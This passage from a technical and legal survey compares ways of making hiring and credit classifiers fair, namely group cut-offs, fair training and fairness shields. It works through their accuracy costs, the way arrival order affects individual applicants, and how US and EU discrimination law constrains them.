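Fixed post-processing changes only how the company turns scores into decisions, not the model's weights. Hardt, Price and Srebro set out the best-known version in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). As *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) explains, they showed that randomised adjustment of an existing score can achieve equal opportunity, or the stricter condition of equalized odds, without retraining the model. Equalized odds, also called error-rate parity, requires equal acceptance rates across groups among the qualified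 and also among the unqualified.

Suppose each language group has 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants, and the model gives each applicant a high or low score. The company accepts everyone with a high score.

| | Qualified accepted | Unqualified accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 75% |
| Group B | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 65% |

For equal opportunity, the company needs the same number in the first column for both groups. It can achieve this by accepting a random 20% of the speakers of B with low scores. This adds 10 of the 50 qualified people it had rejected and 16 of the 80 unqualified ones. Both groups now have 60 qualified people accepted, and the share of correct decisions in group B falls from 65% to 62%. With a more finely graded score, the company could lower B's cut-off and would need a lottery only for people who score exactly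 at the cut-off.

Equalized odds is harsher because the model distinguishes qualified from unqualified applicants less well in group B, and no adjustment of the high and low scores can fix that. The best the company can do is make its decisions about A equally poor. For each speaker of A, it follows the model with probability 0.6, accepts regardless of the score with probability 0.14 and rejects regardless with probability 0.26. It then accepts 0.6 × 60 + 14 = 50 qualified speakers of A and 0.6 × 10 + 14 = 20 unqualified ones, which matches B. The share of correct decisions drops to 65% for group A and does not improve for group B.

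If the company allowed a gap of 0.1, it could leave every decision in the original table alone, because the two groups differ by 10 points in each acceptance column. Cruz and Hardt (*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, 2023) describe the same effect in a real model, where allowing a gap of 0.05 removed the need for randomisation. They also published software that finds the best cut-offs for any permitted gap.

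Reject option classification, which Kamiran, Karim and Zhang proposed in 2012, is a simpler method that reverses only uncertain decisions. Suppose the normal cut-off is 0.5, the model accepts speakers of B less often, and the developer treats scores between 0.4 and 0.6 as uncertain. Within that band, the company accepts every speaker of B and rejects every speaker of A. This is equivalent to a cut-off of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Like a fairness shield that penalizes reversals according to the model's confidence, the method concentrates its reversals on borderline cases, but the developer fixes the band in advance and the method does not use the record of earlier decisions.

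Cut-offs that equalise a sample of past applicants may not equalise future ones. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) therefore aims for a smaller gap on the sample than the developer will tolerate. If the margin is large enough, the gap in the whole population exceeds the limit only with a small probability that the developer chooses. The guarantee covers the rule's acceptance probabilities, so the gap in an individual run can still exceed the limit by chance.

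The best cut-offs can also be hard to defend. Wilms and Heitz describe a treatment that helps sick patients and harms healthy ones, with fairness measured by each group's average benefit. In their simulated population, most of the best trade-offs involved treating the members of one group who were less likely to be sick, because withholding treatment from those who needed it most was the most efficient way to bring that group's average benefit down to the other's. This can't happen under demographic parity, where the best rule always accepts the people in each group with the highest chances of success.

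### Whether correcting afterward is good enough

Many researchers have assumed that post-processing must be inferior because it requires few resources. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says that training-time methods typically achieve the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness because they optimise both together. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), Woodworth and colleagues argued that the most accurate model may discard information that a fair rule would need, and that no later correction can recover it.

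Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of all applicants are qualified. Group membership alone predicts who is qualified with 90% accuracy, and a skills test does so with 80% accuracy, with errors unrelated to group. Because group is the better predictor when the two disagree, the most accurate model ignores the test, accepting everyone in one group and rejecting everyone in the other. A post-processor that receives only these decisions has no information about an applicant except their group. To satisfy equalized odds, it has to accept the same random share of both groups, so it is right half the time. Following the test would also satisfy equalized odds, with 80% accuracy.

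The problem disappears if the post-processor receives probabilities instead of decisions. In the favoured group, applicants who pass the test have a 0.97 probability of being qualified, and those who fail have a 0.69 probability. In the other group, the probabilities are 0.31 and 0.03. If the company sets the cut-off at 0.8 for the favoured group and 0.2 for the other, it accepts exactly the applicants who pass. The objection to correcting bare accept and reject decisions is therefore strong, but it is much weaker when the post-processor corrects a good score.

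Cruz and Hardt cite Hardt, Price and Srebro's 2016 result that if a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, the best cut-offs on those scores give a rule close to the best possible fair one. Cruz and Hardt tested about 11,000 models to see whether real scores are close enough for this to hold.

Earlier comparisons of post-processing with other fairness methods had two flaws. Researchers often required post-processing to make groups exactly equal while allowing the competing method a small gap, and the competing method often started from a better underlying model. Cruz and Hardt removed the second flaw with a step they call unprocessing. They take a model trained for fairness and choose the group cut-offs that make it most accurate, ignoring fairness, to see how good its underlying scores are.

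For each of five large census datasets, they trained 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings each. They unprocessed all the models, picked the most accurate one and adjusted its cut-offs to every level of equalized odds in steps of 0.01. On every dataset, this model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error.

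Training for fairness still helped on three of the five datasets, where the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt conclude that in these cases the method worked by finding better scores, possibly because some fairness methods use far more computing power. The reductions method, for example, took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

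Their evidence is limited to tabular data and equalized odds. Scores for images or text may be further from the true probabilities. The evidence also depends on the company knowing each applicant's group when it decides.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests don't all agree. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compared its own training penalty with post-processing on the Adult data, again with gender as the protected attribute. The equal opportunity gaps were almost the same, at 2.3 and 2.1 points, but accuracy was 83.3% with the training penalty and 80.3% with post-processing. This is evidence for training-time methods, but the comparison didn't unprocess the models, so better underlying scores could account for part of the difference.

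Wilms and Heitz found the opposite on the same dataset. They compared a simple logistic regression using group cut-offs with a training-time method by Liu and Vicente that searches for good trade-offs between accuracy and the gap in acceptance rates. The cut-offs did better throughout, even at the point of highest accuracy, where both groups had the same cut-off and knowing an applicant's gender gave no advantage. Wilms and Heitz chose the best of 10,000 pairs of cut-offs on the same data they used for the reported results. This favours their method, but the effect should be small with 40,222 people.

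The largest recent comparison also favours post-processing, though under unusual conditions. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) trained models on synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records, with noise added to protect privacy. They scored each method by its distance from perfect accuracy and a zero gap. Post-processing came closer than training-time methods in 79.2% of 11,088 paired comparisons, and closer than methods that change the training data in 72.8%.

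Angelozzi and Arcolezi found that post-processing had an average advantage of 0.029 over training-time methods on their scale. For a model with 80% accuracy, that is like reducing the gap from 20 points to about 14. Two features of the test helped post-processing. Noise in the training data hurts methods that have to learn fairness from it, and the post-processing score counted only the better of two methods and left out a third that had done less well. Angelozzi and Arcolezi also adjusted the post-processing on real data, but the ranking stayed the same when they repeated this step with private data.

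Combining the two approaches seems to add little. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained models until the gap fell below a set level and then applied post-processing. The results generally lay between those of the two methods alone.

Large language models haven't replaced either approach for this kind of data. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), conventional methods consistently did better than methods that try to reduce bias through a prompt's wording and choice of examples.

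*Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) calculated the best achievable trade-off between fairness and performance for several datasets and found that both group cut-offs and a leading training-time method fell well short of it. This is compatible with the theorem of Wilms and Heitz because the theorem applies to cut-offs on the true probabilities, and a real company has only estimates.

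On tabular data with a good score, the evidence favours training the most accurate model available and adjusting its cut-offs. A company that doesn't know its applicants' groups, or can't legally use them, has to rely on training instead, though it may end up with much the same rule. In the experiment by Wilms and Heitz, Liu and Vicente's method had no access to anyone's gender when making decisions, but as the permitted gap shrank, it in effect lowered the cut-off for one gender and raised it for the other.

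## What each approach guarantees and what it costs in accuracy

The evidence for fair training and group cut-offs comes from gaps measured over large test sets, which show how a model treats two groups on average. Cano and colleagues object that a method that is fair on average can still produce biased individual runs. A defender of cut-offs can reply that a gap caused by chance isn't discrimination, and that closing it means overruling sound recommendations. How much this dispute matters in practice depends on how often a model that is fair on average produces a biased run.

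### How far a fair model gets

The models trained on the Adult census data allow a rough estimate. With ordinary training, the model accepted 24% of men and 7% of women. With DiffDP, it accepted 13% of both. Suppose a run consists of 100 people drawn at random from these data, about two thirds of them men, and the bias threshold κ is 0.1. For the DiffDP model, the difference between the two observed acceptance rates averages about zero, with a standard deviation of

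√(0.13 × 0.87 × (1/67.5 + 1/32.5)) ≈ 0.072

The gap therefore exceeds 0.1 in about one run in six, compared with about five in six for the ordinary model. Fair training prevents most of the violations, but the rest come from chance, so making the model fairer would not remove them.

The DiffDP model would break the threshold less often in longer runs, in about 5% of runs after 200 decisions and 1% after 340. Reaching the same rates with a threshold of 0.05 would take four times as many decisions. Relying on averages is therefore risky mainly in short runs, such as screening 100 candidates.

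| Method | What it limits | When the limit applies | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with a penalty | Nothing specific, though the gap usually shrinks | No set time | No guarantee |
| Fixed cut-offs with a safety margin | The gap in acceptance probabilities | As long as the population stays the same | A confidence level the developer chooses |
| Fixed-horizon shield | The gap in the actual record | Once, after T decisions | Every possible run |
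| Energy shield, tolerated range | The gap in the actual record | At all times after an initial period | A probability the designer chooses, such as 95% |
| Energy shield, long-run target | The gap in the actual record | In the limit | Probability 1 |

In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions about the permitted range, a shield can enforce any fairness property with high confidence if cost is ignored, but keeping the cost low is harder.

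### The fixed-horizon experiment

Cano and colleagues tested fixed-horizon shields on seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, using the Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing datasets. For each combination, they trained a classifier in five ways: ordinary training, DiffDP, HSIC, LAFTR and Prejudice Remover. They set thresholds of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, with a horizon of 100 decisions for demographic parity and 75 for equal opportunity, and simulated 30 runs per setting. Building each shield took at most about 1.5 seconds and 1.3 GB of memory.

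Without a shield, the classifiers broke the demographic parity threshold in 44% of cases (42.5% in the paper's detailed statistics) and the equal opportunity threshold in 65%. With a shield, they never broke either one. The proof already implied this, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works.

Shielded runs often ended with a fairness gap far below the threshold. The median gap was 42% of the threshold for demographic parity and 21% for equal opportunity, and at least a quarter of the equal opportunity runs ended with no gap. A shield that reversed only as many decisions as necessary would tend to finish closer to the threshold, so gaps this small suggest that the shield often had to give nearly everyone the same decision.

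### Reading the accuracy losses

The preprint describes the loss of accuracy as small in most cases, and the published version says shielded classifiers are usually "slightly" less accurate. The tables support this for demographic parity but not for equal opportunity. At a threshold of 0.1, the loss is below 4% in 35 of the 70 combinations of case, training method and fairness measure. On German Credit, every loss for equal opportunity is above 50%.

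It isn't clear whether these percentages are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy. Cano and colleagues define the loss as the difference in accuracy with and without the shield, which suggests percentage points, but the published table gives the losses only "in %". The ordinary German Credit classifiers are right about 75% of the time, so a loss of 59 points would leave an accuracy of 16%, well below the 30% that a shield would get by rejecting everyone. If the loss is instead a share of the original accuracy, the shielded classifier is right about 31% of the time, which is much more plausible.

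Both versions of the table are also missing three of their seven row labels. In the preprint, the four remaining labels appear beside the first, third, fifth and seventh rows. The cases seem to be in alphabetical order, so the missing labels are probably Adult by race, COMPAS by gender and German Credit by age. The next table assumes these labels and shows the losses for ordinary classifiers at a threshold of 0.1, along with the share of accuracy that each would lose if a shield rejected everyone.

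| Case | Accuracy without shield | Loss, demographic parity | Loss, equal opportunity | Loss from rejecting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 85.2% | 1.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Adult, race | 85.2% | 1.2% | 11.6% | 11.9% |
| Bank, age | 91.3% | 8.7% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| COMPAS, gender | 65.3% | 1.8% | 18.4% | 16.6% |
| COMPAS, race | 64.8% | 1.0% | 18.9% | 15.9% |
| German, age | 74.7% | 3.5% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
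| German, gender | 75.5% | 0.5% | 54.4% | 60.3% |

The last two columns are so close that the equal opportunity shields probably rejected almost everyone. The match also suggests that the losses are shares of the original accuracy. The periodic shields' losses come from the same table, so they are probably shares too. The Dynamic shield's loss of 0.5 to 2.1 would then be about 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

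### Why equal opportunity is so expensive

Only qualified applicants count toward equal opportunity, so if everyone still to come is unqualified, the gap will stay where it is until the horizon. The shield can't rule this out at any point, so to guarantee a fair result it must keep the gap within the threshold after every decision, not just the last one.

Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the shield has accepted everyone so far, including qualified people from both language groups. If it now rejects a speaker of A who turns out to be the nth qualified speaker of A, that group's acceptance rate among qualified people falls to (n − 1)/n while group B's stays at 1. The gap is 1/n, so the rejection is safe only if n is at least 10. Because no one's qualification is known in advance, the shield has to accept every speaker of A until nine of them have proved to be qualified. The same reasoning applies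 to group B, and to a shield that began by rejecting people.

In the bank data, only about 11% of people have the positive label, so a run of 75 contains eight or nine of them on average. In most runs neither group has ten such people, and nearly everyone has to get the same answer.

This explains why the answers were uniform, but not why they were so often rejections. On German Credit, a shield that accepted everyone would have been right 70% of the time.

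Loosening the threshold to 0.2 lets the shield make its first exception at the fifth qualified member of a group instead of the tenth. The ordinary classifiers' equal opportunity losses on German Credit then fall, but they are still large at 36% by age and 25% by gender. For demographic parity at the same threshold, the largest loss for an ordinary classifier is 2.9%, on the bank data.

### What the shields assumed about the classifiers

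Cano and colleagues built the shields by assuming that the classifier was equally likely to recommend accepting or rejecting any applicant, and that every intervention carried a penalty of 1. They did not use the classifiers' real behaviour, so the shields may be far from optimal for those classifiers, but the fairness guarantee still holds.

In the bank data, a single early decision could greatly change how often the shield must intervene. The published accuracy figures imply that the ordinary classifier accepts about 9% of people. Suppose the first of 100 applicants is the only one in the small age group, and the classifier recommends accepting. If the shield accepts this applicant, the group's acceptance rate is 1, so the shield must accept at least 90 of the other 99 people. The classifier would accept about nine of them, so the shield has to reverse about 81 rejections. If the shield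 rejects the first applicant, it can accept up to nine of the other 99 and needs only a few more interventions.

A shield that used the classifier's real acceptance rate would override the classifier to make the early rejection. But a shield based on a 50% acceptance rate treats a future of mostly acceptances and one of mostly rejections as equally likely, so it always confirms the first recommendation. A few runs like this could account for much of the 8.7% loss on the bank data, the highest of the seven for demographic parity. Estimating the probabilities from the classifier's past recommendations might reduce the loss considerably, but the experiment didn't test this.

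### Whether fair training helps the shield

A shield should have less to correct when the classifier is already fair. Cano and colleagues report that the median accuracy loss is smaller for classifiers trained to be fair, but that the loss depends more on the dataset than on the training method. They compare each shielded classifier with the same classifier unshielded, so their measure leaves out the accuracy lost through fair training. The table below includes that loss for demographic parity at a threshold of 0.1, averaged over the seven cases.

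| Training method | Accuracy without shield | Average loss from shield | Accuracy with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4% | 2.7% | 75.2% |
| DiffDP | 75.7% | 2.1% | 73.9% |
| HSIC | 76.4% | 1.8% | 74.8% |
| LAFTR | 76.6% | 2.0% | 74.9% |
| Prejudice Remover | 76.0% | 2.4% | 74.1% |

All four fair training methods reduce the average accuracy lost when a shield is added, but each lowers the classifier's own accuracy by more than that reduction. With a shield, the ordinary classifier is still the most accurate on average, though its lead over LAFTR and HSIC is small. The ranking is the same if the losses are in percentage points, but better-tuned penalties might change it.

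The benefit is also uneven. On the Adult dataset, with race as the protected attribute, DiffDP cut the model's gap in acceptance rates from 10.9 to 5.4 points, but the shield's loss rose from 1.2% to 2.5%. On the German Credit dataset, with gender as the protected attribute, the ordinary classifier's gap was already small, and three of the four methods increased the shield's loss. Each figure comes from 30 runs, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

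For equal opportunity, the apparent benefit of DiffDP can be misleading. On the Adult dataset, with gender as the protected attribute, DiffDP more than tripled the equal opportunity gap, yet the accuracy lost to shielding fell from 11.7% to 8.5%. The shield rejected nearly everyone, and the DiffDP model lost less accuracy because it was less accurate to begin with.

Counting interventions gives a clearer picture. *Energy Shields for Fairness* reports how often three shields intervened over 500 decisions. These are averages over six cases from the Adult, COMPAS and German data:

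| Shield | Ordinary training | HSIC | DiffDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 8.9 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Energy | 26.4 | 23.6 | 24.0 |
| Static-Fair | 26.4 | 21.6 | 22.5 |

Fair training roughly halves the Dynamic shield's interventions but has much less effect on those of Static-Fair and the energy shield. This is probably because Dynamic evaluates the whole record of decisions. Chance variation matters less as the record grows, so much of what Dynamic still has to correct is the model's own bias, which training can reduce. Static-Fair starts again every 50 decisions and has to correct the chance variation in each period. The energy shield has a stricter long-run target and sometimes intervenes even when the record is well within the tolerated range. On COMPAS, with groups defined by gender, both Static-Fair and the energy shield intervened more often after fair training than before it.

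### Training and enforcement in one model

A developer can build the constraint into the network instead of adding a shield after training. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) proposes a final layer that, during both training and use, replaces each batch of scores with the closest batch that meets a fairness limit. Suppose two speakers of A score 0.8 and 0.6, two speakers of B score 0.5 and 0.3, and the average scores may differ by at most 0.1. The layer lowers both A scores by 0.1 and raises both B scores by 0.1, which reduces the difference from 0.3 to 0.1.

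While the limit is binding, the layer blocks any training signal that would change the difference between the groups' averages, so the network learns to be accurate with the correction applied and still depends on the layer for fairness.

The guarantee is weaker than a fixed-horizon shield's in two ways. It covers average scores, and groups with equal average scores can still have different acceptance rates. It also applies to each batch separately, so fair batches can add up to an unfair record, just as fair periods can. Troxell and colleagues prove a limit on the combined gap. In the earlier example, where two fair periods added up to a gap of 0.04, that limit is 0.2.

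For small batches, a strict limit would distort the scores too much, so a penalty on unfairness is used instead. The penalty rises after a batch whose gap between groups exceeds the limit and falls after one whose gap stays below it. In the long run, the average gap per batch is then at most the limit, but the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. The gap can only be measured in a batch that has members of both groups, so the method suits a lender that processes applications in batches better than a company that answers candidates one at a time.

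### The comparison that would settle more

Neither set of experiments compares a shield with well-chosen group cut-offs on the same runs. Cano and colleagues compared shielded classifiers with unshielded ones, and the large studies of cut-offs measured gaps over whole test sets. The theorem of Wilms and Heitz implies that the best cut-offs should be at least as accurate as a shield on average, but they can't guarantee fairness on every run. How much accuracy a shield gives up to provide that guarantee is still an open question.

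A useful test would start from the most accurate scores available and send the same sequences of applicants through tuned cut-offs, a shield, and a shield placed after the cut-offs. Researchers would build the shields from the classifier's real acceptance rates and confidence, then report each system's accuracy and the share of its runs that exceed the threshold, at several horizons.

The closest existing figure comes from the DiffDP model on Adult by gender, which has almost no bias without a shield. At a threshold of 0.1, the demographic parity shield lowered the model's accuracy by 0.4%, or about one extra wrong decision in every three runs of 100. By the estimate above, the shield prevents a violation in about one run in six. If tuned cut-offs gave a similar result, a company with short runs could add a demographic parity shield with little loss of accuracy. For equal opportunity, better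 estimates of the classifier's behaviour could help the shield choose between accepting and rejecting nearly everyone, but it would still need to give uniform answers early in the run.

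## Whether a person's decision may be changed to balance the record

A shield that reduces accuracy only slightly over a hundred decisions can still deny one applicant a job. In Cano Córdoba's hiring example, the shield rejected the 49th candidate, whom the classifier had recommended, if that candidate was borderline. Someone with an identical application could have got the job a few weeks earlier, when the record was different.

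### How arrival order affects identical applicants

The two-applicant example shows how large the effect can be. For a person whom the classifier recommends accepting, the table gives the chance of acceptance under the optimal shield and under the one that waits for the second applicant before intervening.

| Shield | Language | Applies first | Applies second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | A | 0% | 60% |
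| Optimal | B | 100% | 50% |
| Waiting | A | 100% | 60% |
| Waiting | B | 100% | 95% |

The 60% combines two cases. Half the time, the first applicant also speaks A, and the shield confirms the recommendation. The other half, the first applicant speaks B, and the shield has to repeat its decision on that applicant, which was an acceptance 20% of the time. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, defined the principle that this seems to violate. Individual fairness requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people for the task at hand, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1. For accept or reject decisions, the condition is

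|P(accept x) − P(accept y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Two people with no relevant difference must therefore have the same chance of being accepted. Dwork and colleagues say that deciding which differences are relevant is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could propose a way to measure these differences and open it to public debate.

They also explain why equal acceptance rates are not enough. A firm whose auditors count minority interviews can invite enough minority candidates without trying to choose the strongest ones. The rates then look fair, but the strong candidates the firm passed over gain nothing.

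They show that if a classifier is individually fair, any further processing of its output that ignores who the person is leaves it fair. At a given point in the record, a fairness shield applies a single rule to all speakers of A, based on the recommendation and the intervention cost. It therefore treats two similar speakers of A who might apply at that point at least as similarly as the classifier does. This guarantee does not hold between speakers of different languages or between people who apply at different points in the record.

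If most members of a small group differ from most of the majority in relevant ways, a rule that satisfies both parity and individual fairness may have to treat nearly everyone alike. Dwork and colleagues therefore propose what they call fair affirmative action, which relaxes individual fairness between groups but keeps it within each group. A fairness shield does not preserve it within groups either, because the shield's rule changes with the record.

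In *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, Gupta and Kamble (2018) extended the idea to decisions made in sequence. Their stricter version, fairness-across-time, compares each person with everyone before and after. Fairness-in-hindsight requires only that a person do at least as well as similar people did earlier, allowing for any differences between them. Under this rule, an applicant refused in April has a complaint if the company accepted an identical applicant in March, but not if it accepts one in May. Gupta and Kamble compare this to courts following precedent.

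A shield could satisfy fairness-in-hindsight and still guarantee parity, since accepting everybody does both. But once it had accepted one kind of applicant, it could never reject that kind afterwards. If group A's acceptance rate rose too high, the main remedy left would be to accept more kinds of applicant from group B, and the shield would then have to keep accepting those kinds too.

Gupta and Kamble's algorithm avoids getting stuck by starting cautiously. For example, a bank new to a market gives everyone a small loan, learns who repays and then raises the amounts. Hiring has no equivalent of a small loan, so a cautious start would mean rejecting everybody.

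A looser rule could compare each applicant only with recent ones. *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision* (2021) describes such a rule for prices, which requires a customer group's price to stay close to what that group paid over a set number of recent periods. A company could also keep the shield unchanged and look for inconsistent decisions. The monitor in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) checks each new decision against all earlier ones and lists those with similar inputs but different outcomes. If the monitor received the full applications and the shield's final decisions, a recruiter could review the conflicts it lists, though reversing a decision might unbalance the record again.

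### What other methods do to individuals

Other methods besides shields also change individual outcomes to help a group. If the cut-off is 0.55 for speakers of language A and 0.45 for speakers of language B, two people who each have a 0.5 chance of being qualified get different decisions because of their language. Fair training can have the same effect less visibly. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) reports an argument by Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova that openly treating groups differently reduces disparities more effectively than indirect methods and is easier to reason about.

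This reply works against a critic who accepts group cut-offs but objects to shields. It doesn't answer the objection about order. A company can publish its cut-offs, and every speaker of A with a score of 0.5 will get the same answer all year. It can publish a shield's rules too, but an applicant would still need to know that day's record to work out the answer.

However, the order in which candidates arrive can matter even without a shield. *Individual Fairness in Prophet Inequalities* (Arsenis and Kleinberg, 2022) considers a firm that has one vacancy and must accept or reject each candidate before seeing the next. The firm's best strategy is to start with a high standard and lower it as candidates run out. A weak candidate therefore has a chance only late in the process, while a strong one does best early, before somebody else takes the job.

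Arsenis and Kleinberg call a hiring procedure time-independent if the chance of hiring a candidate of a given quality doesn't depend on when they arrive. They show that a firm can meet this standard, and also ignore candidates' identities, while hiring someone worth on average at least half as much as the best candidate. If the firm must always fill the job, it can't have such a guarantee for any fixed fraction of the best candidate's worth.

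A shield can also be time-independent, at least in the two-applicant example. By using lotteries, it can give each kind of applicant the same chance of acceptance in either position and still prevent every violation. The lowest expected cost for such a shield is 0.289, compared with 0.177 for the optimal shield. The shield that achieves this accepts speakers of B with probability 8/15 if the classifier recommends them and 1/30 if not. It accepts speakers of A with probability 1/15 whatever the classifier recommends, so their merit does not affect their chance of acceptance.

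A different kind of protection is to base the intervention cost on the classifier's confidence, so that anyone who loses out is more often a borderline candidate, whose rejection a recruiter could also have defended without the shield. This is better than choosing at random, but it has two limits. The fairness rule takes priority over any intervention cost, so the shield will reject even an outstanding candidate if it has no other way to stay within the threshold. And if the classifier is less sure about one group, decisions about that group have a lower intervention cost, so its members bear more of the reversals, as speakers of A did in the two-applicant example.

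### Forbidding new rejections

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to "levelling down", which means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off. They are concerned with losses that don't help the other group. The early rejection in the two-applicant example is such a loss because it doesn't free a place for anyone, whereas a company with ten vacancies that rejects a speaker of A may free a place for a speaker of B.

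A specification could rule this out by allowing the shield only to turn rejections into acceptances. A fair shield would still exist for both demographic parity and equal opportunity, because it could accept everybody. However, the shield would have to stay close to accepting everybody.

Suppose the company has accepted a of n_A speakers of A and b of n_B speakers of B, with k decisions left. In the worst case for group B, all the remaining applicants speak A and the classifier recommends every one of them. The shield has to confirm these recommendations, so a guarantee of demographic parity requires at every point that

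(a + k) ÷ (n_A + k) − b ÷ n_B ≤ κ

and the same with the groups exchanged. Take a horizon of 100, a threshold of 0.1 and a record of 38 applicants from each group, which leaves 24 decisions. If the company has accepted 28 from each group, both rates are 0.737. But group A's could still rise to 52/62, or 0.839, and the gap would be 0.102. The shield must therefore have accepted at least 29 of the 38 in each group, even if the classifier recommended rejecting all 76 people.

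When places are limited, the guarantee can be lost entirely. If a company has 50 places and the first 50 applicants are all recommended speakers of A, the shield must accept them, which leaves no places for speakers of B.

The rule is much easier to follow if the company wants balance only in the long run. The shield can then close the gap just by raising the lower acceptance rate, which would have been possible in the two-group simulation from *Energy Shields for Fairness*. It would never turn an acceptance into a rejection, although two identical speakers of B could still get different decisions.

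Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates for each group in place of equality between groups. A shield that guaranteed each group an acceptance rate of at least 30% would also only have to change rejections to acceptances. After 38 applicants from each group, it would need to have accepted 12 from each instead of 29, because it wouldn't have to allow for a sharp rise in the other group's rate. But it wouldn't usefully limit the gap between the groups, since one could have a rate of 30% and the other 100%.

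### The law in the United States

Federal law prohibits much of what a fairness shield for hiring would do. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 amended Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, to bar employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to "race-norming", the practice of ranking test-takers only against others of their own race.

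If a court considers a screening model a test, the provision covers group cut-offs as well as shields. If not, Title VII's general ban on refusing to hire someone because of a protected attribute still applies. An applicant whom the model recommended and the shield rejected would have unusually clear evidence, since the shield's log would record that their group changed the outcome. Title VII doesn't list language as a protected attribute, but a court might treat it as a stand-in for national origin.

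In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighter promotion exam. The city had discarded them because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates, and it feared a lawsuit for disparate impact, which means using a practice that disadvantages one group without adequate justification, whatever the employer's intention. The Court held that an employer may take such a race-conscious step only with a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable, and that a gap in the results isn't enough by itself.

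A fairness shield responds only to the gap between groups, which may be due to chance in short runs. The Court also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. That supports changing the model before deployment, provided the finished model doesn't use different standards for different groups.

The Supreme Court upheld some voluntary affirmative action plans under Title VII in 1979 and 1987. The 1987 plan treated sex as one factor among several and set no fixed quota, whereas a shield's hard threshold can make group membership decisive.

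Since 2025 the federal government has also put less pressure on employers to close gaps. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed such rules from its regulations for federally funded programs. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and Title VII lets private plaintiffs bring disparate-impact claims. An employer can therefore still be sued for ignoring a large gap or for using a shield to close it.

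The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other attributes. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally stops lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgage monitoring. Many lenders therefore couldn't give the shield this information, which is its most important input. The regulation has allowed special credit programs for disadvantaged groups, but in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to restrict these programs and to end disparate-impact liability under the regulation. Lenders need to check the regulation's current wording on both points before relying on it.

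A safety shield that rejects loans with repayments above the applicant's income avoids most of these problems, because it never reads a protected attribute.

### The law in the European Union

EU law leaves more room for positive action (measures that compensate for a group's disadvantages), but the Court of Justice has limited automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule that automatically favored women over equally qualified men wherever women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar rule because employers had to consider each candidate individually and could decide in the man's favor. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a rule that preferred a less qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex.

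A fairness shield would have difficulty meeting these conditions. It reverses decisions automatically, and it can't establish that two candidates are equally qualified because its inputs don't include their qualifications. If the historically favored group falls behind by chance, the shield will also help that group, which can't be justified as compensation for disadvantage.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes most AI systems for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10(5) lets providers of these systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. This exception suits a developer who tests and retrains a model better than a shield that needs every new applicant's group for as long as it runs. Sex and age aren't among the specially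 protected categories of data, so a shield for those attributes doesn't need the exception. Being allowed to process either kind of data doesn't by itself allow a provider to base decisions on a person's group.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, including by disregarding or reversing its output. If a recruiter can overrule the shield, the shield's guarantee no longer covers the company's actual decisions.

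These duties were originally due to apply to hiring and credit systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest and letting more organisations use sensitive data to correct bias. The Act as amended sets the date and conditions that now apply.

### When the shield only advises

In one variant, which Cano and colleagues call a "fairness filter", the shield corrects only the advice given to a human expert. This appears to avoid several of the legal difficulties, but what it achieves depends on how the expert uses the advice.

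Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and the classifier recommends accepting 60 speakers of A and 40 speakers of B. The shield changes ten recommendations in each group, so that 50 from each are recommended. If the expert reads the files and reverses half of these changes, the company accepts 55 and 45, a gap of 0.1 in acceptance rates. If the expert reverses them all, the gap returns to 0.2, the same as without the shield.

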